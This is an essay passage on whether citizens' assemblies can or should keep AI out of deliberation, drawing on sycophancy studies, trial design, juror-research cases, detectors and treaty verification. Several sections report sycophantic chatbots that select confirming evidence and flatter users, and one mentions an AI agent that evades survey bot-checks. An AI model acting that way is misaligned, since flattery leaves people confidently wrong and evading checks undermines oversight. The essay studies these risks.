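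An AI that answers questions can also leave a member worse off without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) combines a theoretical model with an experiment, and finds that when an AI chooses information to fit a user's hypothesis, she becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. Suppose a member suspects that judges are harsher before lunch and asks a chatbot for examples. Every example it finds may be real, but she will still learn nothing about whether she is right, because she sees only cases that support her suspicion. Costello's model was instead set up to find evidence against what the person believed.

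Weinberg warns that if an AI gives each participant background material tailored to their education, people at the same table may end up working from different facts. A citizens' assembly depends on shared evidence that members can consult when they disagree.

In an assembly of 96 people, staff could provide much of this help instead of AI. If each member sends in two questions after a learning weekend and a researcher spends 15 minutes on each, the answers take 48 hours, or a day's work for six people. The organisers could then share all the answers with every member. A patient, private conversation about a belief that someone is embarrassed to hold is harder to replace. Members may prefer to discuss such a belief with a machine, and few assemblies employ anyone to spend half an hour talking through one member's belief.

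### Working out what one values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use AI to help people describe their values before they compare them. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should respond in a difficult case, such as a request for advice about an abortion. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what she would pay attention to in making such a choice. It then writes the result on a card for her to approve. Participants then read stories in which someone stops acting on one card's value and starts acting on another's, and judge whether that person has become wiser. If they think so, an arrow is added from the first value to the second. The researchers call the resulting map a moral graph, and look for the values that many arrows point to.

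In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, about nine in ten felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if it did not favour their own value. Values from people with direct experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top without anyone naming those people as experts. This is encouraging for value reflection because it suggests that people with opposed slogans can recognise wisdom in one another.

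But the chatbot writes the card, so Aoyama's worry about his own tool applies here too. Both a faithful card and a flattering one would make people feel well represented.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, in experiments on personal conflicts, flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% in a live conversation. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person. An assembly member who prepared with such a system might arrive at the deliberation with a clear, confident view that leaves out the people it would harm.

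Developers can design most of the flattery out of a chatbot. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers built three versions of a chatbot to affirm users' views, stay neutral or challenge them, all with the same instructions on tone and format. Organisers could require the neutral or challenging kind, but they can't control which chatbot a member uses at home.

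A facilitator can ask the same probing questions as an AI. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a voice-based AI that interviewed participants for 45 minutes each about their lives and beliefs, and completed more than 90 interviews in two days. Interviewing the assembly's 96 members this way would take 72 hours, or six hours for each of the 12 facilitators. That would be feasible for an assembly, and the facilitators would then know the people at their tables, but it wouldn't be possible for a million people.

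### Who takes part, and at what price

AI help matters most to people who can't easily take part in an ordinary meeting. Weinberg lists automatic captions, sign-language interpretation, translation, and discussions that people who are caring for someone or live far away can join at different times. He adds that the early evidence on such tools is mixed. Translation is the clearest gain. Without AI, Esch would have needed interpreters in seven languages, which few towns could find or pay for.

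The same systems can fail the people they are supposed to help. Tessler, Evans and their co-authors acknowledge that a model that predicts how a member would vote may be less accurate for someone who writes non-standard English. A statement could then favour the views of members who write standard English. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put them under "community impact" or leave them out. When comments arrive in several languages, summaries often frame the issue as the majority does.

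It's also unclear whether AI gets shy people to speak. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, when the AI facilitator wrote to the whole group, it prompted quiet members in about three groups in five, yet members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as in groups without it. An AI coach that helps people prepare beforehand might do better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes such coaching but does not test it in an assembly.

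Cost is the other barrier. Fulay and colleagues note that assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At an illustrative price of $300,000, each of the 96 members costs about $3,100, and giving 10,000 people the same experience would cost about $31 million. AI would reduce only part of that because, although it can take and merge notes, members who meet in person still need meals, hotel rooms and payment for their weekends. Online meetings save more, with or without AI. Participants also spend their own time, and Low and colleagues observe that AI mediators speed up the mediator's work without reducing the reading and writing that people must do.

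Delay also does harm. Tessler, Evans and their co-authors cite the rewriting of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates debated at length. The process was widely praised, but it took 20 years. Faster summaries would not have removed the disagreement, though better tools might have saved months that mattered to patients on the waiting list.

### Accepting a decision one opposed

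Members who lose the ballot have to live under the article, as do millions of people who did not take part. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result losers' consent. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen it. They randomly assigned 181 people to take part in the AI interview or not, and to explore a visual display or not. The display charted earlier interviewees by their predicted support for a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and let participants hear clips of them describing their own experiences.

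Every participant faced decisions that went against her stated preference. Even so, those who had used the display found the process more legitimate, trusted it more, understood others better and saw them as more rational. They were not consistently more curious about other people or more willing to engage with them, and for some the display seemed to emphasise how divided everyone was.

The people in the recordings were real, and their voices may have produced most of the effect. An AI-free assembly could publish recordings of its own members and of the witnesses who moved them, with a human editor choosing the clips. AI adds the ability to choose from thousands of interviews and to find, for each listener, three people who disagree with her and have relevant experience. Organisers could also use such a display after an AI-free assembly had voted, since a rule that protects the members'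 deliberation doesn't have to cover how the public later hears about it.

This gain should be weighed against Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's finding that Germans expected deliberation to be worse when AI facilitated it. Their respondents were judging a process they had not tried, whereas Fulay and colleagues asked people who had just used one. Both findings could be right, because an assembly that uses AI might put off some of the people it invites but satisfy those who come.

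### Who would bear the losses

A ban on AI affects some members more than others. A lawyer's wife who is not allowed to ask a chatbot about administrative law can ask her husband. A night cleaner who reads slowly and knows no lawyers may have nobody to ask, and the chatbot was the closest thing she had to an educated friend. If the facilitator is good, neither loses much when AI is excluded from the sessions, but the cleaner loses much more when it is excluded in the weeks between them, unless the organisers provide another source of help.

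| Help that AI could give | Who would miss it most | Human replacement for 96 members |
|---|---|---|
| Live translation | Members who don't speak the main language well | Interpreters, usually two per language so that they can take turns |
| Captions and simpler texts | Deaf members and slow readers | A live captioner and an editor who writes plain language |
| Private preparation | Members who rarely speak in public | About six hours of interviews per facilitator |
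| Answers between sessions | Members without well-informed friends | About 48 hours of research per learning weekend |
| Merging the tables' notes | Staff, more than members | Many hours of work overnight |
| Reaching thousands more people | Everyone the lottery did not pick | None at a realistic price |

More funding can therefore make up for most of the losses inside a single assembly, but the members who need the most help are also the most expensive to support without AI. An organiser who bans AI without raising the budget in effect leaves those members to bear the losses. The loss in the last row is an exception, because no amount of ordinary staffing would bring a whole population into the conversation. Anyone who thinks the whole population should take part in value reflection, rather than have 96 people do it on their behalf, should count this as the main loss.

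### A trial with and without AI

The evidence so far comes from short tasks, online groups and comparisons of AI help with no help, so it can't settle how much a real assembly would lose by excluding AI. University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* calls for experiments with language models as facilitators and even as expert witnesses. The closest experiment so far, described in Jäske, Kulha and colleagues' *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, took place in Finland in spring 2026, when about 400 university students deliberated about AI in higher education. The researchers varied separately whether students used AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helped combine their viewpoints, and measured knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion.

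That design can show which kind of help matters, but only if the effects are fairly large, because each comparison sets about 200 students against 200. If they sat at tables of eight, as in the example, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations, but probably not one of 0.2. Students are also a narrow group, and University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass* reports that technology, science and social science students were slightly over-represented among the 680 who volunteered. Their final recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* included AI-free tasks in every student's courses, so taking part in a study of AI did not stop them from wanting limits on it.

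A trial for the 96-member assembly would recruit members for many assemblies on the same constitutional article and randomly assign each assembly to use or bar AI for translation, preparation, questions and merging notes. Both arms would have the same budget, which the arm without AI could spend on interpreters and researchers. Matching staff instead of budgets would be simpler but would test a badly funded ban. The organisers should assign whole assemblies rather than tables, because members from different tables talk over lunch and vote on a single text.

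A trial of unconnected individuals needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2², or about 393 people in each arm, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That difference is small. If AI raised members' scores by that much, a random member of the AI arm would outscore a random member of the other arm about 56% of the time.

People at the same table influence one another, so eight of them give less information than eight strangers. If their answers have a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35, to about 530 per arm. That is six assemblies of 96. But members of one assembly also share speakers, a venue and a mood, which makes even people at different tables slightly alike. Small correlations of this kind matter a great deal because each member has 88 colleagues at other tables:

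| Correlation between members at different tables | People needed per arm | Assemblies per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 530 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 875 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1,220 | 13 |

Each arm would need about one more assembly to allow for the uncertainty of having so few. On the middle assumption, 22 assemblies at $300,000 each would cost $6.6 million. Asking members the same questions before the first weekend would reduce the number of assemblies needed, perhaps by a third, because the analysis could then adjust for initial differences.

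The researchers should name one main outcome in advance. With ten outcomes that AI did not affect, and that varied independently, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 40%. A good candidate is whether members understand the other side. Each would write the best case against her own view, and people who hold that opposing view would grade it without knowing which arm she was in. Further measures would include:

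- **Knowledge:** a test on facts such as the error rates of welfare systems and of officials.
- **Equality:** shares of speaking time, and whether members with little schooling or another first language see their points in the final text.
- **Quality of the article:** ratings by constitutional lawyers who don't know how each assembly worked.
- **Losers' consent:** how legitimate the result seems to members who voted against it.
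- **Lasting judgment:** views six months later, after members have learned exactly what the AI contributed, and how well they argue a new question without it.
- **Sameness:** whether the articles from AI-assisted assemblies resemble one another more than the others do.

The last measure addresses the fear that one model would push every table in the same direction. It would be the hardest to get right because each assembly produces only one article, and ten articles per arm could reveal a strong similarity but not a slight one.

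Members will know which arm they are in, so some of any difference between the arms would reflect what they think of AI. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, separate some of these influences by comparing automated online moderation with human moderators online and face to face. A third arm of AI-free assemblies with an ordinary budget would be worth adding if money allowed, because a hurried government would most likely choose that version. The trial would also take at least a year, and newer models would be available by the end, so the organisers should report results for each kind of help, such as translation or merging notes, rather than for a particular product.

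## Whether an AI-free space can be enforced

A trial that compares assemblies with and without AI works only if members of the AI-free assemblies don't use it. The arguments for excluding AI also assume this. Organisers can search a room, but they can't search members' homes or undo their years of talking to chatbots, so the rule gets harder to enforce the more it covers beyond the meeting itself.

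### Closed rooms

In May 2025, 133 cardinals met in the Sistine Chapel to elect a successor to Pope Francis. CBS News reported that they swore to keep the voting secret before the master of ceremonies ordered everyone else out. They had already given up their phones, tablets and laptops, which officials put into sealed bags labelled with each cardinal's name, according to the Irish news site The Journal. The Italian Catholic news agency SIR reported that security teams also searched the chapel and the cardinals' residence for hidden microphones. Support staff took an oath too and risked excommunication if they broke it, according to OSV News' *Vatican security for conclave sets a gold standard for organizations, says expert*.

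As the cardinals prepared for their first vote in the conclave that elected Pope Leo, security officials detected an active mobile signal in the chapel, despite its jamming equipment, and an older cardinal found the phone in his pocket. Interaksyon's *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026) takes the story from a book by two Vatican correspondents, who don't suggest that he had any motive for keeping it. The oath and the bags did not prevent his mistake, but the monitoring caught it.

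An assembly could copy some of this cheaply. Organisers could provide lockers for phones at the door and lend simple offline devices to members who need captions or a dictionary. British and US law bars private users from jamming mobile signals, so organisers there could not use a jammer. The conclave also had advantages that no assembly has. It lasted two days, the electors slept on site, and all of them belonged to a church that could punish them. The 96 members drafting an article on AI would go home after each of six weekends.

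The drawback of the conclave's secrecy is that Catholics get no official account of why the cardinals chose as they did. The public knows about the votes, such as Robert Prevost's 20 to 30 on the first ballot and 108 on the fourth, only because cardinals discussed them for the book, which the rules strictly forbid. So the secrecy held much better during the meeting than after it.

The 1787 constitutional convention in Philadelphia relied mostly on its members' discipline to keep its debates secret. Its secrecy rule, quoted in Teaching American History's *Prioritizing Secrecy*, barred delegates from publishing or passing on anything said in the house unless they had permission. The delegates adopted the rule without debate and mostly kept it. George Washington, who presided, enforced it strictly, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Tuesday, May 29, 1787*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar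 Association's *The Founding Fathers Kept a Secret* cites the discovery of some notes on the floor as a sign of how seriously the delegates took it.

James Madison defended the Constitutional Convention's secrecy rule because it protected free discussion and spared the public "a thousand erroneous and perhaps mischievous reports", according to Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*. Thomas Jefferson called it an abominable precedent that only the delegates' ignorance of the value of public discussion could excuse. His objection had some merit, because Madison's notes did not become public until 1840 and Americans argued over ratification without the fullest record of the debates.

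However, the Philadelphia rule restricted what delegates could reveal about the debates, whereas an AI-free rule has to restrict what participants bring into them. Delegates could read any book or newspaper and use its arguments on the floor the next morning. The convention is therefore a good precedent for candid discussion but provides little evidence about whether a group can be insulated from outside influence.

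Because of this difference, an AI-free assembly doesn't need Madison's secrecy. Journalists could attend, and organisers could publish everything that members say. But if transcripts appear after each weekend, a campaign could feed them to a language model and send every member a message that answers the doubts she expressed on Saturday. Organisers could hold the transcripts back until the final ballot, but the public would then have to wait a few months to read them and would lose the chance to correct mistakes before the ballot.

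Even when people deliberate in person, someone has to enforce the rules. A juror in a California murder trial told The Signal (*Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case*, 2026) that some fellow jurors spent deliberations on their phones because they had lost interest in the discussion. The judge eventually declared a mistrial over one juror's use of social media.

### Staff, drafts and witnesses

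A rule against AI in facilitation and drafting applies to a few dozen people whom the organisers employ, so the organisers can write it into their contracts. Most breaches would probably be accidental, because word processors now complete sentences and video-meeting software can summarise discussions. Staff would have to switch such features off or work on paper. Drafting in front of the members also helps, since they can see each sentence appear and ask where it came from.

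It is harder to keep AI out of evidence because witnesses prepare it elsewhere. Courts have started to face this problem. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) recommends asking every expert witness which AI tools went into a report. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), written for lawyers in Queensland, advises firms to keep the first draft of any witness statement they tidy with a chatbot, in case they have to prove that the chatbot added nothing.

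An assembly could ask its experts for both. It would still depend on their honesty about how they prepared in private, although an expert who speaks publicly under her own name has a reputation to lose. Organisers can far more easily check whether an expert can defend her claims without notes when members question her. If she can, it matters less whether AI wrote her slides. This test doesn't satisfy a strict rule against AI in the evidence, because she may have learned the argument from a chatbot, but it does catch experts who are only reading an argument out.

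### Jurors between sessions

Juries offer the closest test of what members would do between weekend sessions. Courts tell jurors to decide on the evidence alone, but usually send them home at night with their phones. In *Juror Contempt*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, quotes a commentator who notes that jurors have done their own research for centuries and that only the internet is new.

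In a 2010 report by Cheryl Thomas of University College London, 12% of jurors in high-profile trials, where there is more to find, said they had actively looked for information about their case, according to The Independent's *Jurors don't understand judge's directions, study finds*. She interviewed 239 jurors for a later study, covered in the Law Gazette's *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use* (2013). Six per cent had looked up legal terms from the case, 1% had looked up people involved in it, and 23% were unclear about what the rules on internet use allowed. Some of the confused jurors thought they couldn't even check their email.

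These jurors were admitting to conduct they could have been prosecuted for, so the true rates may be higher. The studies also predate chatbots, which make the most common offence much easier. A juror who wants to know what "intent" means can now ask a chatbot instead of finding a legal website and working through it.

Some courts now name AI in their warnings to jurors. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) invited comments on an instruction for civil trials that bans "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT" along with search engines, online dictionaries and social media. The ban would apply 24 hours a day until the verdict. The U.S. Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) has judges warn jurors about electronic communication as early as jury selection. An assembly would need to put its warning in the invitation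 letter, because people start looking things up as soon as they know the subject.

In June 2026, a prospective juror in Georgia asked ChatGPT about a murder case and told others waiting for selection what it answered. The judge held that person in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial until November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

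Older kinds of research cause the same damage. A month earlier, a High Court judge in Ireland had discharged the jury in a rape trial after four and a half hours of deliberation, because some jurors had researched the case online against his explicit instructions. The court never learned which jurors had done so, according to the Irish Times' *Jury discharged in rape trial after members searched internet about case* (2026). In England, juror Peter Taylor discovered that a complainant's partner had a criminal record, told his fellow jurors and urged them to look too. He received a 12-month suspended sentence, according to UKNIP's *Swindon Juror Jailed for Illegal Research in Sexual Offence Trial*, although the headline describes him as jailed.

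In each of these cases, the court found out because the juror had told other people and one of them spoke up. A juror who looked something up and kept quiet would have gone unnoticed. A survey of American judges and lawyers has the same limitation, since respondents could report only the incidents they knew about. The National Center for State Courts' *Jurors and New Media Research Highlights* reports that 200 of 867 respondents had encountered at least one case of juror misconduct involving new media, and the State Justice Institute's *Findings on Jurors and New Media* adds that such incidents usually came to light during the trial.

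### A breach that almost nobody reported

The Court of Appeal's *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a ban on juror research failed. In March 2025 a jury convicted five Just Stop Oil activists, by 11 votes to one, over a plan to get into Heathrow Airport. The judge had warned jurors against research at the start and regularly afterwards, and each juror had a leaflet about the penalties. The evening before the verdicts, Juror 5 made seven Google searches in six minutes about a co-defendant who had pleaded guilty. The next morning he told the other jurors that he had been googling.

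One juror said she didn't want to hear about the research. Another said it no longer mattered because they had already written their verdicts, and a third put a finger to his lips. Only Juror 4 complained, and he did so after the trial. He was almost certainly the juror whom the others had accused in a note of refusing to listen to argument. The other jurors whom police later contacted all denied hearing anything about research, but the court concluded that Juror 4 had told the truth.

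There was little physical evidence either. The police seized four devices, could not get into one of the phones, and returned a laptop and a tablet unexamined. The judges called the thoroughness of the investigation unsatisfactory and accepted that Juror 5 might well have searched on another device. They could still assess the damage because the one phone the police examined held a list of searches and web pages, and nothing in it seemed likely to have prejudiced him against the activists.

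A juror who consults a chatbot would leave a court with less to examine than one who reads a news article. A judge can usually still find the article online, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently a minute later. According to the National Law Review, before a court could consider whether a chatbot's answer influenced the verdict, it would have to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked and what the chatbot answered. The review identified no civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, which it attributes to poor detection.

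In nearly every respect, an assembly would be less able than a court to enforce a ban on AI. It has no police force, and its members get to know one another over months, which makes it awkward to report a friend. Thomas found that even jurors, who are strangers, were less willing to report a fellow juror's misuse of the internet than bullying or suspected jury tampering.

Courts can also start again with a new jury, but this is hard on the people involved. If an assembly cancelled its work whenever a member used a chatbot, any member who expected to lose the vote could end the process by using one and admitting it. An assembly needs a smaller remedy. It could follow American courts, which tend to reserve mistrials for clearly prejudicial information, according to the State Justice Institute. A facilitator could ask the member to tell the table what she had read, then let the experts and other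 members respond. This works well for a false statistic about welfare errors, but less well if the chatbot has changed how she sees the question, because she may not know what to report.

### The arithmetic for 96 members

Even a low rate of rule-breaking makes full compliance unlikely in a large group. If each of the 96 members has a 5% chance of using AI against the rule, and they decide independently, the chance that all comply is 0.95⁹⁶, or 0.7%. A single table of eight has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of full compliance, so on average about four of the 12 tables would include a rule-breaker. Thomas's surveys make 5% a plausible guess.

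| Chance that each member breaks the rule | Expected rule-breakers | Chance that all 96 comply | Chance that a table of eight complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 38% | 92% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 0.7% | 66% |
| 12% | 11.5 | less than 0.001% | 36% |

For complete compliance to be as likely as not, each member's chance of ever breaking the rule would have to be about one in 140. If the 5% applied separately to each of the five gaps between the six weekends, about 22 members would break the rule at least once. Members also don't decide independently. Those who hear someone at their table describe using a chatbot may conclude that everyone is doing it, as Taylor's fellow jurors might have done if the foreperson hadn't reported him.

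Software that claims to recognise AI-written text is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose members write a short statement before each weekend, and a detector catches 90% of those who used AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who didn't. If an average of 4.8 out of 96 members use AI, the detector flags on average 4.3 of them and 4.6 innocent members, so about half of those flagged broke the rule. That share falls as fewer members use AI, to 15% if only 1% do.

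AI-text detectors vary widely in quality. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, who would be among the assembly members most in need of help. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tried made very few errors on longer passages. If the rate of false accusations fell to 0.5%, nine in ten accusations would be correct. But assembly members mostly talk, so a detector would have no text to check if a member read a chatbot's argument on Thursday and put it in her own words on Saturday.

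### Meetings online

Organizers of an online assembly can't collect members' phones at the door, and they have no easy way to tell whether members are people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed nearly all of the attention checks researchers use to screen out careless respondents and bots. A written online deliberation that relied on similar checks would be just as vulnerable to such an agent.

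Proof-of-personhood schemes solve part of the problem of keeping AI out. They give each human one credential, for example after an iris scan or a passport check, and let her show a website that she is a unique person without revealing who she is. This stops one campaigner from running 500 accounts, but it can't stop a real person from reading out what a chatbot has written in another window. Someone could also lend or sell her credential to an AI agent, so the scheme proves only that a human once enrolled.

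A live video call is better evidence of presence, because members see a face and hear hesitation, but fake video is improving and a second screen stays out of view. Organisers could watch members through their webcams and lock down their computers, as online exams do. Few people would welcome that at home for six weekends, and it would still miss a phone behind the laptop. It would be more tolerable for members to join from a supervised room in a local library, on a computer the organisers provide. They would travel less than to a national venue, though people who can't leave home would again need another arrangement.

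### Before the first letter

Excluding AI from a deliberative space cannot remove the influence it has already had on the members. The National Law Review reports that half of Americans had used a chatbot by 2026, up from a third in 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. This doesn't prove that the speakers' opinions changed, but it shows that AI influences how people speak even when they are not using it. People who have never used a chatbot can also absorb this influence from colleagues or newspapers.

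In a 2026 English case, a complainant in a rape trial used a chatbot to prepare for cross-examination, and the court learned of it only because she offered screenshots from her phone as evidence. The defence argued that nobody could now tell her own memory from what the chatbot had suggested, and the trial collapsed. According to Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony*, the Court of Appeal warned that even an honest witness might shift her emphasis after reading AI-generated answers, or come to believe that events had happened differently. The court still ordered a retrial, so it evidently thought a fair hearing was possible despite the exposure.

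A member's values are even harder to separate from their sources than a witness's memories are. Other evidence may show whether a witness correctly remembers what happened on a particular night. But if a member has discussed punishment with a chatbot for three years, there is no earlier record of her view to go back to, and she never formed the view she would have held without those conversations.

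The law on juries suggests a workable limit. New Mexico's proposed instruction bans research on the case but does not require jurors to ignore their background and education. The English courts likewise exclude outside material about the case but treat each juror's experience of life as one of the jury's strengths. An assembly could similarly ask members to stop using AI on its subject once they are invited, and accept their past AI use as part of their background. Selection by lottery would then bring in heavy users and people who avoid AI in roughly the same proportions as among the public. This wouldn't remove an influence shared by most of the population, but members would be no more exposed to it than the people they represent.

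### Whether a leaky ban still helps

A ban doesn't have to be complete to serve most purposes. Suppose that without one, half the members would ask a chatbot about the article, and each conversation would move its user five points on a 100-point scale towards letting machines decide welfare claims. The average member's view would move 2.5 points. If a ban cut the share of users to 5%, the average would move 0.25 points, not counting any influence those users had on others at their tables. The other 95% would still get the practice in unaided reasoning that Chwalisz and colleagues value.

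Such a calculation treats rule-breakers as a random sample of members, which they probably wouldn't be. Mildly curious members will mostly obey a clear request not to use AI. Those who break the rule are more likely to be people who badly want to win, or whose employers sell welfare software. A ban could then leave the most partisan members with the best-prepared arguments and conscientious members without help. Secret use is also harder to answer than open use, because the other members don't know that the arguments came from a chatbot. And once members suspect one another, they may discuss how an unusually fluent speaker wrote her remarks and ignore what she said.

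The effect of a few breaches also depends on the margin of the vote. At a 5% breach rate, the chance that more than ten members break the rule is below 1%. An article that passed by 60 votes to 36 would still have passed by 50 to 46 if ten rule-breakers had all voted the other way, but three switched votes would reverse a 50 to 46 result. Organisers could therefore require a margin large enough to withstand any plausible number of breaches, though this ignores members whom the rule-breakers persuaded.

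Organisers can also reduce the reasons for cheating. Among the jurors Thomas questioned, 82% would have liked more information on how to deliberate, and about half wanted guidance on what to do when a legal issue confused them. Every juror who had received written directions found them helpful. People who look up a legal term are often trying to do the job well. If a researcher answers members' questions within a day or two, most members lose their main reason to ask a chatbot, and they are likely to break the ban much less often than they would without that service.

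### Laws that could back a closed space

England has the most developed legal model. The Juries Act makes it a crime for jurors to research their case or share that research with each other. *Part 26 Jurors* of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires a written warning that the penalty may be prison, a fine or both. A FutureLearn course on the law explains that the offence covers visiting the scene as well as searching online, and that judges can make jurors hand over their phones. A parliament could apply similar provisions to an assembly with an amendment of a few lines.

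Copying the criminal penalty that jurors face would probably be a mistake. Courts summon jurors, who have little choice, but people can ignore an invitation to an assembly, and most already do. Threatening them with prison for asking a chatbot a question would lower the response further, and would most likely put off nervous people and those who already distrust the state. Attendance conditions, such as handing in phones, need only the member's agreement. Organisers could dismiss a member who broke them or withhold part of the member's payment.

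English law also makes it an offence for jurors to disclose their deliberations. An assembly should leave this rule out, because its members need to be free to report a breach. In the Heathrow case, the court office first told Juror 4 that it couldn't discuss his complaint, and he had to send the details to a senior appeal official.

The law could also target suppliers. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that several Chinese AI companies had disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam, to stop candidates from photographing the questions. That works for a few hours on a few days, but blocking every question about welfare and criminal justice for four months would deprive a whole country of help to restrict 96 people, and a member could still use a model that runs on her own laptop. A narrower law might forbid companies and campaigns from sending members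 AI-generated messages about the article while the assembly sits. It would resemble the ban on approaching jurors, and investigators could search company records instead of citizens' homes.

### Rival states

The long reflection has no organiser and no court to enforce its rules. How a rule could be enforced depends on what it excludes. Ord wants to postpone a few radical technologies, above all superintelligence, while people keep using narrower tools. States could at least partly verify such a rule, because the most capable systems have so far needed large data centres, a lot of electricity and specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors can count data centres and chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Verification gets harder if developers learn to build equally capable systems with less hardware.

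A rule that kept AI out of deliberation itself would be nearly impossible to verify. An inspector can't tell whether a president asked a model what her country should want, or whether an official did so before he briefed her. Each government would also expect the others to cheat, and would fear negotiating with worse advice than its rivals had. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

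An agreement not to build superintelligence is more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If nine states could build it, as many as now have nuclear weapons, and each had a 1% chance per year of breaking the agreement, the chance that all nine kept it would be 40% after ten years and about 1% after 50. For the agreement to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each state's annual risk would have to fall to about one in 13,000. The risk wouldn't stay constant, since a treaty that survives its first decades may become a habit. Early detection could also let other states stop a violator before it finished, but states would have to keep up the inspections through every war and change of regime.

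A partial ban also protects a long reflection less than it protects an assembly. When five of 96 members use a chatbot, the other 91 still dilute their influence, and an editor or a later parliament may catch the result. When one state of nine builds a superintelligence that it can control, the restraint of the other eight may make no difference. A long reflection would therefore need near-perfect enforcement of the rule against building such systems, which would require a very powerful authority or a very stable agreement. The rule against consulting ordinary AI about values can still work despite many breaches, but between states it might depend on little more than each government's willingness to follow it.
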